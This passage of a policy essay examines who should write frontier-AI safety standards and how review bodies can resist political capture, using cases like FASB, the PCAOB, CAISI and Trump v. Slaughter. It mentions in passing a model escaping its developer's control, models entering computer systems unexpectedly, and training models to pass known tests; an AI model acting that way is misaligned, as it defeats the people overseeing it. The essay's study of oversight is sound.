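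### Companies as authors

Developers know their systems best and can write standards quickly. Those that signed the White House accord will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies' minimum internal standards, due by the end of January 2027, will cover controls, including ones that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. CNA's report does not make clear whether all six companies will adopt the same minimum.

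The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' industry body. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes members' methods "rather than prescribed standards" and says that no such standards exist, which it says makes results from different assessors hard to compare. But a description of current practice easily becomes the standard when nothing else is available, as an auditor hired under the accord in December might find.

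Companies that write a standard together have an interest in choosing one they all already meet. They could also agree on one that excludes a smaller competitor. Their knowledge is essential for designing tests, but it doesn't entitle them to decide how much danger the public should accept.

### Government as author

Government has a better claim to make that decision, since voters can remove it. But the rules a government writes aren't always public. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework defining which models the government would review, with a voluntary process for companies to submit them up to 30 days before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials showed a draft to selected companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it.

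Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some companies feared firms outside the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the process.

Keeping individual test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train on them. That reason doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing which models to test or for passing them. If those criteria are secret, neither officials nor a company that fails can show whether the company was treated fairly.

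California considered a more open method. According to an Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 as it stood in June 2026, a state commission would have written two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for safety. It would have had to publish both, consult working groups and review its standards every year. The governor would have appointed five of the seven members: two from AI businesses of different sizes, an academic, someone from civil society and a representative of workers. The other seats would have gone to the attorney general and the president of the state accountancy board, or people they chose. One politician would therefore have filled most of the seats, although the mixture of interests looks balanced. The more demanding standard would also have covered whether a system's risk was "appropriate", which is as political as the FRONTIER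 Act's test.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could instead supply methods without deciding who passes. King favours this division. An earlier draft of the federal bill would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre. The centre would work best with stable funding and a mandate in law, since the Trump administration has renamed it and changed its priorities.

One body can set the limit and another can write the tests. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider four arrangements for writing tests: government writes them alone, works with contractors, gives grants to outside organisations or leaves the work to the companies. They offer nine criteria for choosing who should write a test, and they treat conflicts of interest as a central problem when companies assess their own models. Government might, for example,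 write a test that depends on classified knowledge of weapons and pay an outside group to write one for deception.

### Consensus standards bodies

Many technical standards come from committees of manufacturers, users, officials and independent experts. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits many of these committees, requires them to respond to objections, offer an appeal and let affected parties take part. On committees that write safety standards, no single interest should normally hold more than a third of the seats.

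These rules help, but organised companies can get round them. In 1980 the US National Fire Protection Association was about to allow plastic tubing for electrical wires in its model code, which many local governments adopted as law. Balanced committees had supported the change, but makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it at the annual meeting, where it lost by 394 votes to 390. The balance on the committees did little good because anyone could pack the final vote. The association rejected an appeal because the steel companies had circumvented its rules without breaking them. A maker of plastic tubing then had to sue, and it won in the Supreme Court in 1988.

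Consensus also takes time. European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline to complete standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, despite about two years of work. A committee like this could write lasting rules on how to keep records or report results, but it would be too slow to update a list of cyber tests.

### Independent experts and the EU code

The European Union had independent experts write its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 academics and other specialists to chair four working groups, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took written comments on each, and delivered the final code in July 2025, about two months late.

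This was quick for a document of its kind, and anyone could see what changed between drafts. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks companies had to assess. The final code names four such risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies must look for other serious risks, but discrimination is no longer on the compulsory list. Anyone who thinks this was a mistake can compare the drafts and object, which would have been impossible with the White House's framework.

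Participation wasn't equal, however, because developers had separate workshops with the chairs. Campaign groups complained that this gave the companies privileged access. The chairs needed to understand how the companies worked, but they could have published full records of the workshops.

The experts also left the hardest decision, how much risk to accept, to the companies. Under the code, each developer defines its own risk levels and justifies the risk it accepts. The Commission can challenge a developer's reasoning, but the code sets no common limit on risk. Perhaps the experts lacked the knowledge to set one. They also had no mandate from voters to decide how much danger Europeans should bear.

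### The Hassabis proposal

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a single American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises stockbrokers under a government regulator and is funded by the firms it supervises. Industry would probably provide most of the new body's funding too, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

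Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, companies could offer a model in the United States only if it passed. The body would at first write the tests in consultation with developers, update them perhaps every quarter, and later create its own secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

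Hassabis had a clear interest in the design, but the design would also bind Google. He told Axios that other leading developers agreed with the general direction and that he wanted the body working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The accord that followed in September did not create the body.

The quarterly tests Hassabis proposes could keep up with new models, and using the same tests for every model would make it harder to favour one company. But he does not explain who would appoint the board or decide how much danger a model could pose and still pass. If an industry-funded body made both decisions, it could gradually adjust its standards to allow whatever its largest contributors wanted to release.

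### Money from outside the industry

The Council on Foreign Relations published a response by two former government AI officials and a technology policy specialist. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept that a body like FINRA could work but would split its job into three parts with separate funding:

- Only money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean.
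- Companies would pay for shared testing tools, so that different evaluators could produce comparable results.
- Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations, perhaps combining the security expertise of the research organisation RAND with the civil-liberties expertise of the Center for Democracy & Technology.

This division makes financial sense. Computing power and testing tools are expensive, and companies can help pay for them without deciding what counts as a good result. Writing specifications costs much less because it mainly requires people.

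Neutral funding is harder to find. Government could provide it, but a hostile Congress or administration could take it away. Foundations could help, though some of the largest donors to AI safety hold shares in Anthropic. A compulsory levy on developers would be more secure, but Nguyen and colleagues don't want any money generated by an AI company to influence the specifications. That seems too strict if legislators set the levy by formula and companies can't withhold it. In Gujarat and in credit ratings, the clearest danger came from clients who could reward or punish a particular reviewer.

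Nguyen and colleagues also recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a particular model at one moment, because models change quickly. This would help with systems that companies adjust every week. But a company with excellent processes can still build a model that is too dangerous to release, so certifying the processes shouldn't replace a limit on the model.

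### The politics of accounting rules

An accounting rule can change the profit a company reports, and with it the share price and managers' bonuses, without changing how much cash the company has. Companies have therefore fought hard over rules that few voters have heard of.

In 1971 the accounting profession's own board tried to make all companies report the investment tax credit in the same way. Companies objected, and Congress passed a law letting them choose how to report it. Two years later the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) replaced that board. The FASB's members worked full-time and gave up their previous jobs, and the board published draft rules, took comments, held hearings and explained its decisions.

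In 1993 FASB proposed that companies count the stock options they gave employees as an expense. At the time, most options did not count as one, even when they were worth millions to the people who received them. Technology companies in particular feared that their profits would appear to fall. FASB received more than 1,700 letters, most of them opposing the proposal. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging FASB to drop it, and Senator Joseph Lieberman later introduced a bill that would have required the financial regulator to approve every new FASB rule.

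FASB gave up the requirement that December. Its 1995 standard encouraged companies to count options as an expense but let them put the cost in a footnote instead. FASB admitted that it had chosen this compromise to end a divisive debate, not because it was the best accounting. It required the expense in December 2004, after Enron and other scandals had weakened the companies' position. The House had voted 312 to 111 for a bill to restrict the requirement, but the Senate did not take it up.

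Companies won in 1994 despite FASB's open procedure, but that procedure left a public record of the argument and of the reason for the retreat, which made it easier for FASB to return to the issue ten years later. The Senate's 88 votes came from both parties, so neither had captured FASB for its own advantage. When the affected companies have supporters in both parties, a rule can become political without becoming partisan.

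Secure funding didn't protect FASB from political pressure either. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, it has received compulsory fees from listed companies, which can't stop paying when they dislike a rule. But during the financial crisis, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman on 12 March 2009 to relax the rules on valuing assets that banks were struggling to sell, or Congress would act. FASB published proposals five days later, closed comments on 1 April and voted for the changes on 2 April. Under pressure from the European Union, its international counterpart had moved even faster in October 2008, changing a related rule without public comment.

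People who write AI standards could face even stronger pressure, since a rule that delays a single release might cost a company billions of dollars. The funding that Nguyen and colleagues propose would protect the writers from the companies' money, but not from legislators who can change the law on the companies' behalf.

### Rules for drafting

Four drafting rules would make a standard harder to use for party advantage. Drafters should settle the criteria before a case arises. OpenAI was still rewriting its framework in August 2026 while deciding what to do with Astra, so a critic could reasonably suspect that it was fitting the rules to the model. A public standard should carry a date, and later changes should apply only to reviews that have not begun. If a new danger makes waiting irresponsible, the authority that sets the standard could issue an emergency change that applies to every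 developer and expires after six months unless it passes the normal procedure.

Reviewers should also ask every developer the same questions. Forlini reported that in June 2026 the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on security before letting them return. It worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July. The models may have posed different dangers, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government based its response on the evidence or on which company was involved.

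Identical questions can still affect companies differently. If reviewers ask whether a developer can withdraw a dangerous model after release, any developer that lets the public download the model must answer no. That is a real difference in risk, so the question is fair, but whoever writes the standards should explain in advance why they included it and how much weight it has.

Reviewers should state their uncertainty in a form that others can check. Suppose a team tries 300 times to get forbidden cyber assistance from a model and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 failed attempts. Real attackers also learn from failure and may try something the team never considered. A standard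 should therefore specify the number and type of attempts as well as the highest acceptable success rate, and let reviewers answer that they cannot tell. Otherwise a politician can present "we found nothing" as proof of safety, or any remaining doubt as proof of danger.

Revisions should follow a timetable. Tests might need updating every quarter, as Hassabis suggests, while legislators could reconsider the tolerable level of danger every two years. If both changed together, a government could raise that level and describe the change as a technical update. Each revision should also have a minimum public comment period that the standard-setter can't shorten. In 2009, FASB gave the public only 15 days to comment.

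## How do parties gain a hold on a review body, and which safeguards work?

A government that dislikes a published standard can get around it without rewriting it. It can appoint new people to apply the standard, dismiss the old ones, cut their budget, narrow their mandate or ignore embarrassing findings. American politicians have done all of these things to technical bodies, and several of the usual safeguards have failed since 2025.

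### Appointment

Congress tried to make the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies, independent of both accounting firms and politicians. The board is a nonprofit corporation funded by compulsory fees, and its five members serve staggered five-year terms. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the members, and the president chooses the SEC's chairman.

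In December 2017, a few months after Donald Trump's nominee Jay Clayton took over the SEC, the agency named five new members to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) at once. It had a nonpartisan reason to do so, since PCAOB staff had leaked confidential inspection plans to KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms. In June 2021, under Joe Biden, the SEC removed the PCAOB chairman it had appointed under Clayton and invited applications for all five seats. In July 2025, with Trump back in office, the board's next chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the new SEC chairman, Paul Atkins.

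The board has therefore lost its leader after each of the last three changes of president. This doesn't prove that its inspectors began to favour anyone. But the studies that found that inspection improved audits used data from before 2017, so they can't show whether the improvement lasts when the leadership changes every four years.

An AI overseer could be even easier to take over. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who writes the rules for IVOs and licenses them, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Senate would apparently have no vote. A president would need only one loyal person in the job and could have the Secretary, whom the president can fire, appoint that person. California has a similar weakness, since the governor appoints the head of the agency that will designate IVOs under SB 813.

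The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft preceding the FRONTIER Act would have had CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, license the reviewers. CAISI's history makes it doubtful that an established centre with technical staff would resist pressure better than a single new official.

### Removal

A president can gain control of a review body faster by dismissing its members than by waiting for seats to open. Congress has often tried to prevent this with "for-cause" protection, which lets the president remove an official only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct.

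Since 2025 Trump has fired or tried to fire 20 board members whom the law protects from removal without cause, at 12 of the 17 full-time federal bodies whose members have this protection. The count comes from Piper's *Dismantling Independence*, an analysis for the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government. Members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

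The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which recalls dangerous toys and appliances, is now run by one Republican, Peter Feldman. The law provides for five members, no more than three from one party, but Trump removed the three Democrats in May 2025 and the other Republican later resigned. Piper reports that the commission has since changed how it weighs costs and benefits in ways that put a lower value on children's lives. A single official could change the assumptions behind an AI review just as easily.

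The legal question reached the justices through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump fired its two Democrats in March 2025, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he was entitled to do so. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The majority considered all of this executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, and concluded that the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it. The ruling overturned what remained of a 1935 decision that had protected the FTC's members for 90 years.

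In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the ruling would disrupt agencies that Congress had created to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise and technical knowledge (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Gillian Metzger, an administrative law expert at Columbia University, told the newspaper that the ruling could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees.

The ruling would almost certainly cover an official who licenses AI reviewers and writes rules for the industry. Congress could still give the Under Secretary a fixed term, but the president could remove the official at any time. The Court has previously allowed some protection from removal for lower-ranking officials with narrow duties, but an Under Secretary who sets the minimum requirements for every safety framework in the country would be hard to describe as one of them.

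The majority left a few possible exceptions. One is the Federal Reserve, because earlier national banks had also operated outside the president's full control. Another is a body that has only "investigative and informative" powers and helps Congress do its own work. An incident investigator might fit the second description, but that isn't certain. The dissent's list of exposed agencies, in The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and makes nonbinding safety recommendations.

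### Budget

Politicians can also close a body by refusing to pay for it. From 1972, the Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on technical subjects such as acid rain and missile defence. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, supervised it. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they set out to cut Congress's own spending, and some still resented the office's sceptical reports on missile defence. In 1995 they ended its funding of about $22 million a year. The office still exists in law, but it has no money or staff.

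Supporters of the PCAOB came close to a similar defeat in 2025. The House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its duties to the SEC. The board survived because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled, on procedural grounds, that the measure did not belong in a bill that could pass by simple majority, and senators dropped it.

Even a modest budget cut could weaken a review body, because each repeat assessment that the FRONTIER Act allows would take staff and money. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that the earlier draft was "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

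### CAISI's mandate and leadership

The Biden administration created the U.S. AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department in late 2023 to test frontier models with their developers' agreement. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new version "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in its title. CIO Dive quoted Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

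The new centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The word "demonstrable" gives officials wide discretion. Testers can demonstrate today that a model helps attack a power grid, but they can't easily demonstrate that a future model will escape its developer's control. An official could therefore stop work on that second risk because it isn't "demonstrable", without denying that it exists.

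The centre kept testing models after the change. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treated the survival of the institute's core mission as a sign of bipartisan support. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, noted that in May 2026 the centre announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. But she also cited a New York Times report in which industry sources described the centre as "sidelined".

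CAISI's leadership has been unstable. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* summarises a Washington Post report that the White House had the center's director, Collin Burns, removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic. Keeping a developer's recent employee out of such a job is defensible, and many professions have a similar waiting period. But if officials had published such a rule beforehand, they would presumably not have appointed Burns, and nobody could have suspected them of singling out Anthropic.

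Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that an official had indicated to reporters that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. By 8 November the centre still had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

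### Selective use of findings

ABC News also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. If only officials can see the results, they can quote the reassuring ones and withhold the rest, even if every test is done honestly.

Published findings can serve a political purpose too. In autumn 2025 CAISI released an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Lutnick said this showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may well have been right, but an administration that publicises the faults of foreign models and says little about those of American ones gives the public a distorted picture.

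A government can also avoid a finding by not asking for it. In September 2022 the British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the country's independent fiscal forecaster, although the office had offered to prepare one. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and the Bank of England stepped in to calm the bond market. The missing forecast was only one cause, but investors noticed it. A government that skipped a review of a frontier model might face no such reaction, because markets don't respond within days to an untested safeguard.

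### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's new task force on AI has no protection against any of these levers, and he didn't claim it was independent. He can dismiss all four of its members, whom Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists as Clayton, who is now the director of national intelligence; the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson; the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael; and the head of the federal personnel office, Scott Kupor.

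According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*, the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. That would make the report due around the start of February 2027. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". That position is reasonable for someone coordinating policy but would be awkward for someone deciding whether a release should wait.

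According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. He knows the model well from his years at the SEC, which supervises both the stockbrokers' self-regulator and the PCAOB. He also knows how an overseer can replace the leaders of a nominally private body.

### Staggered terms and party balance

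Staggered terms are meant to slow such replacements. On a five-member board where one term ends each year, a new president who can only fill vacancies must wait for the third one, between two and three years after taking office, to choose a majority. If the president can dismiss members at will, there is no wait. After *Slaughter*, staggered terms for officials with executive power work only if presidents choose to respect them.

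Many boards also have a party-balance rule, which usually limits each party to a bare majority of seats. Sceptics long suspected that presidents got round these rules by choosing people from the other party who shared their views. Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel tested this in *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), using data on more than 500 appointees to about two dozen federal agencies. They estimated each appointee's ideology mainly from political donations, then compared appointees from the president's party with those from the other party.

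The sceptics were right about earlier decades, when a Republican president could find a conservative Democrat for a Democratic seat. In more recent administrations, appointees from the other party were much further from the president's views. Feinstein and Hemel attribute this largely to the parties sorting into a liberal one and a conservative one, which left presidents with fewer like-minded members of the other party to appoint. Their data cover only who was appointed, so they don't show that balanced boards made better decisions.

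A party-balance rule would probably work less well for AI, because views on AI risk don't divide along party lines. A president who wanted fast releases could fill the other party's seats with people who also wanted them.

The rules also limit how many members one party may have, but they don't require the president to appoint anyone from outside that party. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in March 2025 the White House press secretary answered "No" when a reporter asked whether Trump would appoint Democrats to independent commissions. Piper counted 12 new Republican members and no new Democrats since Trump's return. Nine of the 23 full-time boards with balance rules had no opposition members left.

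Even the limit on how many commissioners can come from the president's party may not last. A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that the Supreme Court would let Trump ignore the limit and appoint two more Republicans to the SEC. This prediction follows naturally from the Court majority's view of presidential power.

### Equal party seats

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, goes further than a bare-majority limit. No party can hold more than three of its six seats, and it needs four votes to act on a possible violation, so neither party can use the commission against the other without at least one vote from outside the party.

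The Federal Election Commission's structure also gives each party a veto. *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter*, published by Executive Functions, explains that the commissioners have regularly split evenly in big cases where a party saw its own interests at stake. Ann Ravel, a former Democratic commissioner, calculated that the share of substantive enforcement votes ending in deadlock rose from 2.9 per cent in 2006 to 30 per cent in 2016. She took part in many of those disputes, so her account of the causes deserves some caution, but nobody seriously denies that deadlocks became common.

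When the FEC's commissioners split evenly, it takes no action, which benefits the accused. An AI panel with equal party seats would also need a rule for ties. Half the members could protect a company they favored every time if ties let releases go ahead, or stop any model they disliked if ties blocked them. A panel that only publishes findings could at least publish both sides' opinions after a tie.

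The independence of the Federal Election Commission (FEC) depended more on custom than on law. The law never protected its members from being fired without cause, but presidents used to consult the other party's leaders before filling that party's seats. Trump broke with this custom when he fired Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat who had served for 23 years. The commission now has too few members to act. Executive Functions argues that neither party would have agreed to create the commission if it had known that a president could direct its enforcement.

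### Joint appointment and published methods

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has resisted party control better than any of these bodies. It estimates what bills will cost, and its estimates can defeat a president's main policy. The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore jointly appoint its director to a four-year term, and by law they must ignore party affiliation when choosing. Either chamber can vote to remove the director, though neither ever has.

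Directors of the Congressional Budget Office have disappointed the parties that appointed them. In 1994 Robert Reischauer, appointed by a Democratic Congress, concluded that the insurance premiums in Bill Clinton's health plan belonged in the federal budget, which helped opponents call them a tax. In 2017 Keith Hall, appointed by a Republican Congress, estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured within a decade. The White House attacked the estimate, and some House Republicans tried to abolish the division that produces the office's cost estimates, but the House rejected the proposal by more than two to one.

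Joint appointment can't explain all of this. When one party controls both chambers, as Republicans did when they chose Hall, it can appoint whomever it likes. The office's openness probably matters at least as much. It explains the assumptions behind its estimates, publishes much of its data and later compares its forecasts with what happened. A director who skewed an estimate to please a party would leave evidence that rival economists could find.

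Politicians have learned to influence a review by changing the question the reviewer is asked. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that Trump's tax bill would add more than $3 trillion to deficits over ten years, on the usual assumption that earlier tax cuts would expire as the law required. Senate Republicans preferred to assume that those cuts would continue, in which case the same bill would save several hundred billion dollars. The CBO published both estimates, so readers could see how much depended on the assumption.

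An AI reviewer could likewise report the risk of releasing a model compared with both a world without the model and one where a rival releases something similar, and let elected officials argue about the comparison.

An AI reviewer would find it harder to copy the openness of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Economists can check the CBO's arithmetic from public data, but much of the evidence about a frontier model is secret. The CBO also learns each year how well it forecast tax revenue, whereas an AI reviewer may wait decades to learn whether its estimate of a small risk of catastrophe was right. The reviewer could build a public record on smaller matters, such as predicting how soon outsiders will break a new safeguard.

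### Fees and endowments

Funding a review body through fees protects it from losing an annual vote on its budget, but someone in government usually controls the fees. The SEC must approve the fee-funded PCAOB's budget each year, and for 2026 it approved one about 9 per cent smaller than the 2025 budget.

Separate funding does little to protect a review body when a hostile official runs it and can refuse the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, so it needs no annual vote in Congress. But in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for the coming quarter. That July Congress also cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

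An endowment is harder to take back. To spend $20 million a year at 4 per cent of its capital, a review body would need $500 million. If six developers each paid a levy of $30 million a year, roughly the middle of Koivula and Tlaie's range, they would fill the fund in less than three years. After that, the developers couldn't threaten to withhold payments. The public would also have less control, since the body would keep its money even if it became lazy or eccentric. And an endowment can't buy access to a model that a developer refuses to share.

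### Bodies outside government

A president can't fire the head of a private nonprofit, so placing the review body outside government seems to solve the problem of dismissal. But American courts limit what a private body may do. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. In 1940 it upheld a coal scheme in which private boards proposed prices and a government agency decided whether to approve them. Private bodies may therefore help to regulate as long as a public agency has the final say.

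Recent cases apply the same principle. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against a private authority that wrote safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing, because the FTC could not change those rules. Congress responded by giving the FTC that power, but courts still disagree about the authority's role in enforcement. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator, from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision.

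Demis Hassabis has proposed an AI standards body like FINRA. If it could keep models off the market, it would need the same kind of supervision. After *Slaughter*, the president would control whichever agency supervised it. If government created the body and appointed most of its board, courts might treat it as part of government anyway, as the Supreme Court did with the PCAOB in 2010.

| Type of body | What it could do | Who could remove its head |
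|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | License reviewers, write binding rules and block releases | The president, at will |
| Office serving Congress | Investigate, test and report, but not issue orders | Congress |
| Private body with regulatory duties | Write and enforce rules under an agency's control | Its own board, though the president controls the agency |
| Private body without legal powers | Publish what companies or a law allow it to see | Its own board |

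A review body can stop a release only if it has the legal power to do so, but that power puts it under the president's control. The two types of body without this power are better protected from that control, and the majority in *Slaughter* accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to help with Congress's own functions. States can also protect their own officials from governors, since the ruling concerns only the president.

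A private body without legal powers can settle an argument if both sides trust it. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers set up the Health Effects Institute to study air pollution, and they fund it jointly. In the 1990s industry critics demanded the raw data behind a Harvard study that linked fine particles to early deaths, but the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality. The institute chose an outside team to examine the data privately, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings.

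That dispute closely resembles the problem of private evidence about AI models. Having two funders with opposing interests also makes it harder for either to gain control, because a manufacturer that withdrew would leave the institute more dependent on the regulator. The arrangement works only while the regulator and the industry have opposing interests. If an administration and the developers both wanted fast releases, a jointly funded body's two funders would want the same answer from it.

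### Public trust

Americans seem to like outside testing. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Asked who should test and evaluate the safety of AI systems, 72 per cent chose independent experts, more than chose either government or the companies. The survey also found that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans.

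Trust in government differs by party. In spring 2025, with Trump in office, the Pew Research Center asked about 3,600 American adults how much they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. Among Republicans and those who leaned Republican, 54 per cent trusted it, compared with 36 per cent on the Democratic side. One survey can't show that these figures would reverse under a Democratic president, but partisans have often changed their opinion of the federal government when the White House changed hands. Voters of the other party would probably distrust a reviewer who visibly belongs to the administration from the start.

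Gallup's result is weaker evidence than it looks. Gallup asked about "independent experts" without giving their names, employers or past opinions, so respondents could imagine people they would trust. When Amodei proposed a specific organisation, METR, critics soon attacked its ties to Anthropic and effective altruism.

### The case for political control

The majority in *Slaughter* made a serious argument against insulating officials from politics. Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, and if the president controls every official, they know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". The majority also said that independent agencies are not really free of politics, because officials who don't depend on the president tend to depend more on Congress.

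The argument is especially strong for frontier AI. Delaying a model could deny patients a useful medical tool or let a foreign rival catch up, and approving one could contribute to a disaster. If five experts with secure jobs get such a decision wrong, the people who suffer can't vote them out. Independence could also let elected officials avoid responsibility by blaming the experts for unpopular decisions.

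But elected officials can be accountable to voters without controlling the findings. A president can answer for the decision to release a dangerous model without being able to dismiss the person who measured the danger. Voters can judge that decision better if the president couldn't influence the measurement. This supports letting elected officials choose the goals and make the final decision, while people they can't easily punish make the findings.

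Britain divides fiscal policy roughly this way. The chancellor sets the targets for borrowing and debt, and the Office for Budget Responsibility judges whether the government is likely to meet them. The chancellor appoints the office's chair, but a committee of MPs can veto both the appointment and any dismissal. After the episode in 2022, Parliament passed a law in 2024 that lets the office assess major tax and spending measures even if the chancellor doesn't ask.

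No division of this kind keeps politics entirely out of the findings, because whoever chooses which models to test, or how much time the reviewer spends on each risk, influences what the reviewer discovers. Elected officials could reasonably set broad priorities in public, as long as the reviewer could also investigate dangers they had overlooked.

The FRONTIER Act already has part of this structure, since an IVO would warn of an imminent catastrophe and the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to restrict the model. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the company could challenge it in court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. These checks don't depend on anyone's job security, so *Slaughter* leaves them intact. But they apply only when the Secretary acts, and a Secretary who received the warning and did nothing would apparently not have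 to explain why.

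## Should the body give a verdict, advice or only findings?

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could warn of a catastrophe but couldn't stop a model. A legislature could give a reviewer a smaller role, by letting it publish only facts, or a larger one, by letting it stop a release itself. The reviewer's work could end in:

- facts alone, for instance that a monitor was off for two weeks;
- facts with recommendations, such as advice to repair the monitor before release, which the company or the government may reject;
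- a pass or fail that carries a legal benefit, such as protection in court for the developer of a certified model;
- an order that stops the release.

When a reviewer reports only findings, a company that dislikes them can still argue about what they mean. Once the reviewer recommends a delay, critics can question its impartiality. Companies and their political allies have more to gain by influencing a verdict, because a certificate with legal benefits is worth money and an order to stop costs money.

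### How the US investigates transport accidents

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil plane crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Its staff collect the evidence, and its members vote on a report that sets out what happened, the probable cause and any recommendations. The board doesn't decide who is legally liable, and it can't fine anyone, ground an aircraft or force anyone to follow its advice. Robert Sumwalt, a former chairman, called recommendations "our biggest tool", the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

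The U.S. Code also bars the use of any part of a board report in a suit for damages over the accident it describes. Courts admit at most the factual portions, not the board's conclusions, according to the law firm CSH Law's *What information from an NTSB report is admissible evidence in court*. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which the court also removed parts of an expert's statement because they drew on the report.

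United Airlines and General Electric used this rule to defend themselves in *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991). The people suing them wanted to show the jury the board's report, and the companies asked the court to exclude it. The rule makes it safer for a company's engineers to speak frankly to investigators, but it deprives victims of an expert opinion on why the accident happened.

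### How often people follow the board's advice

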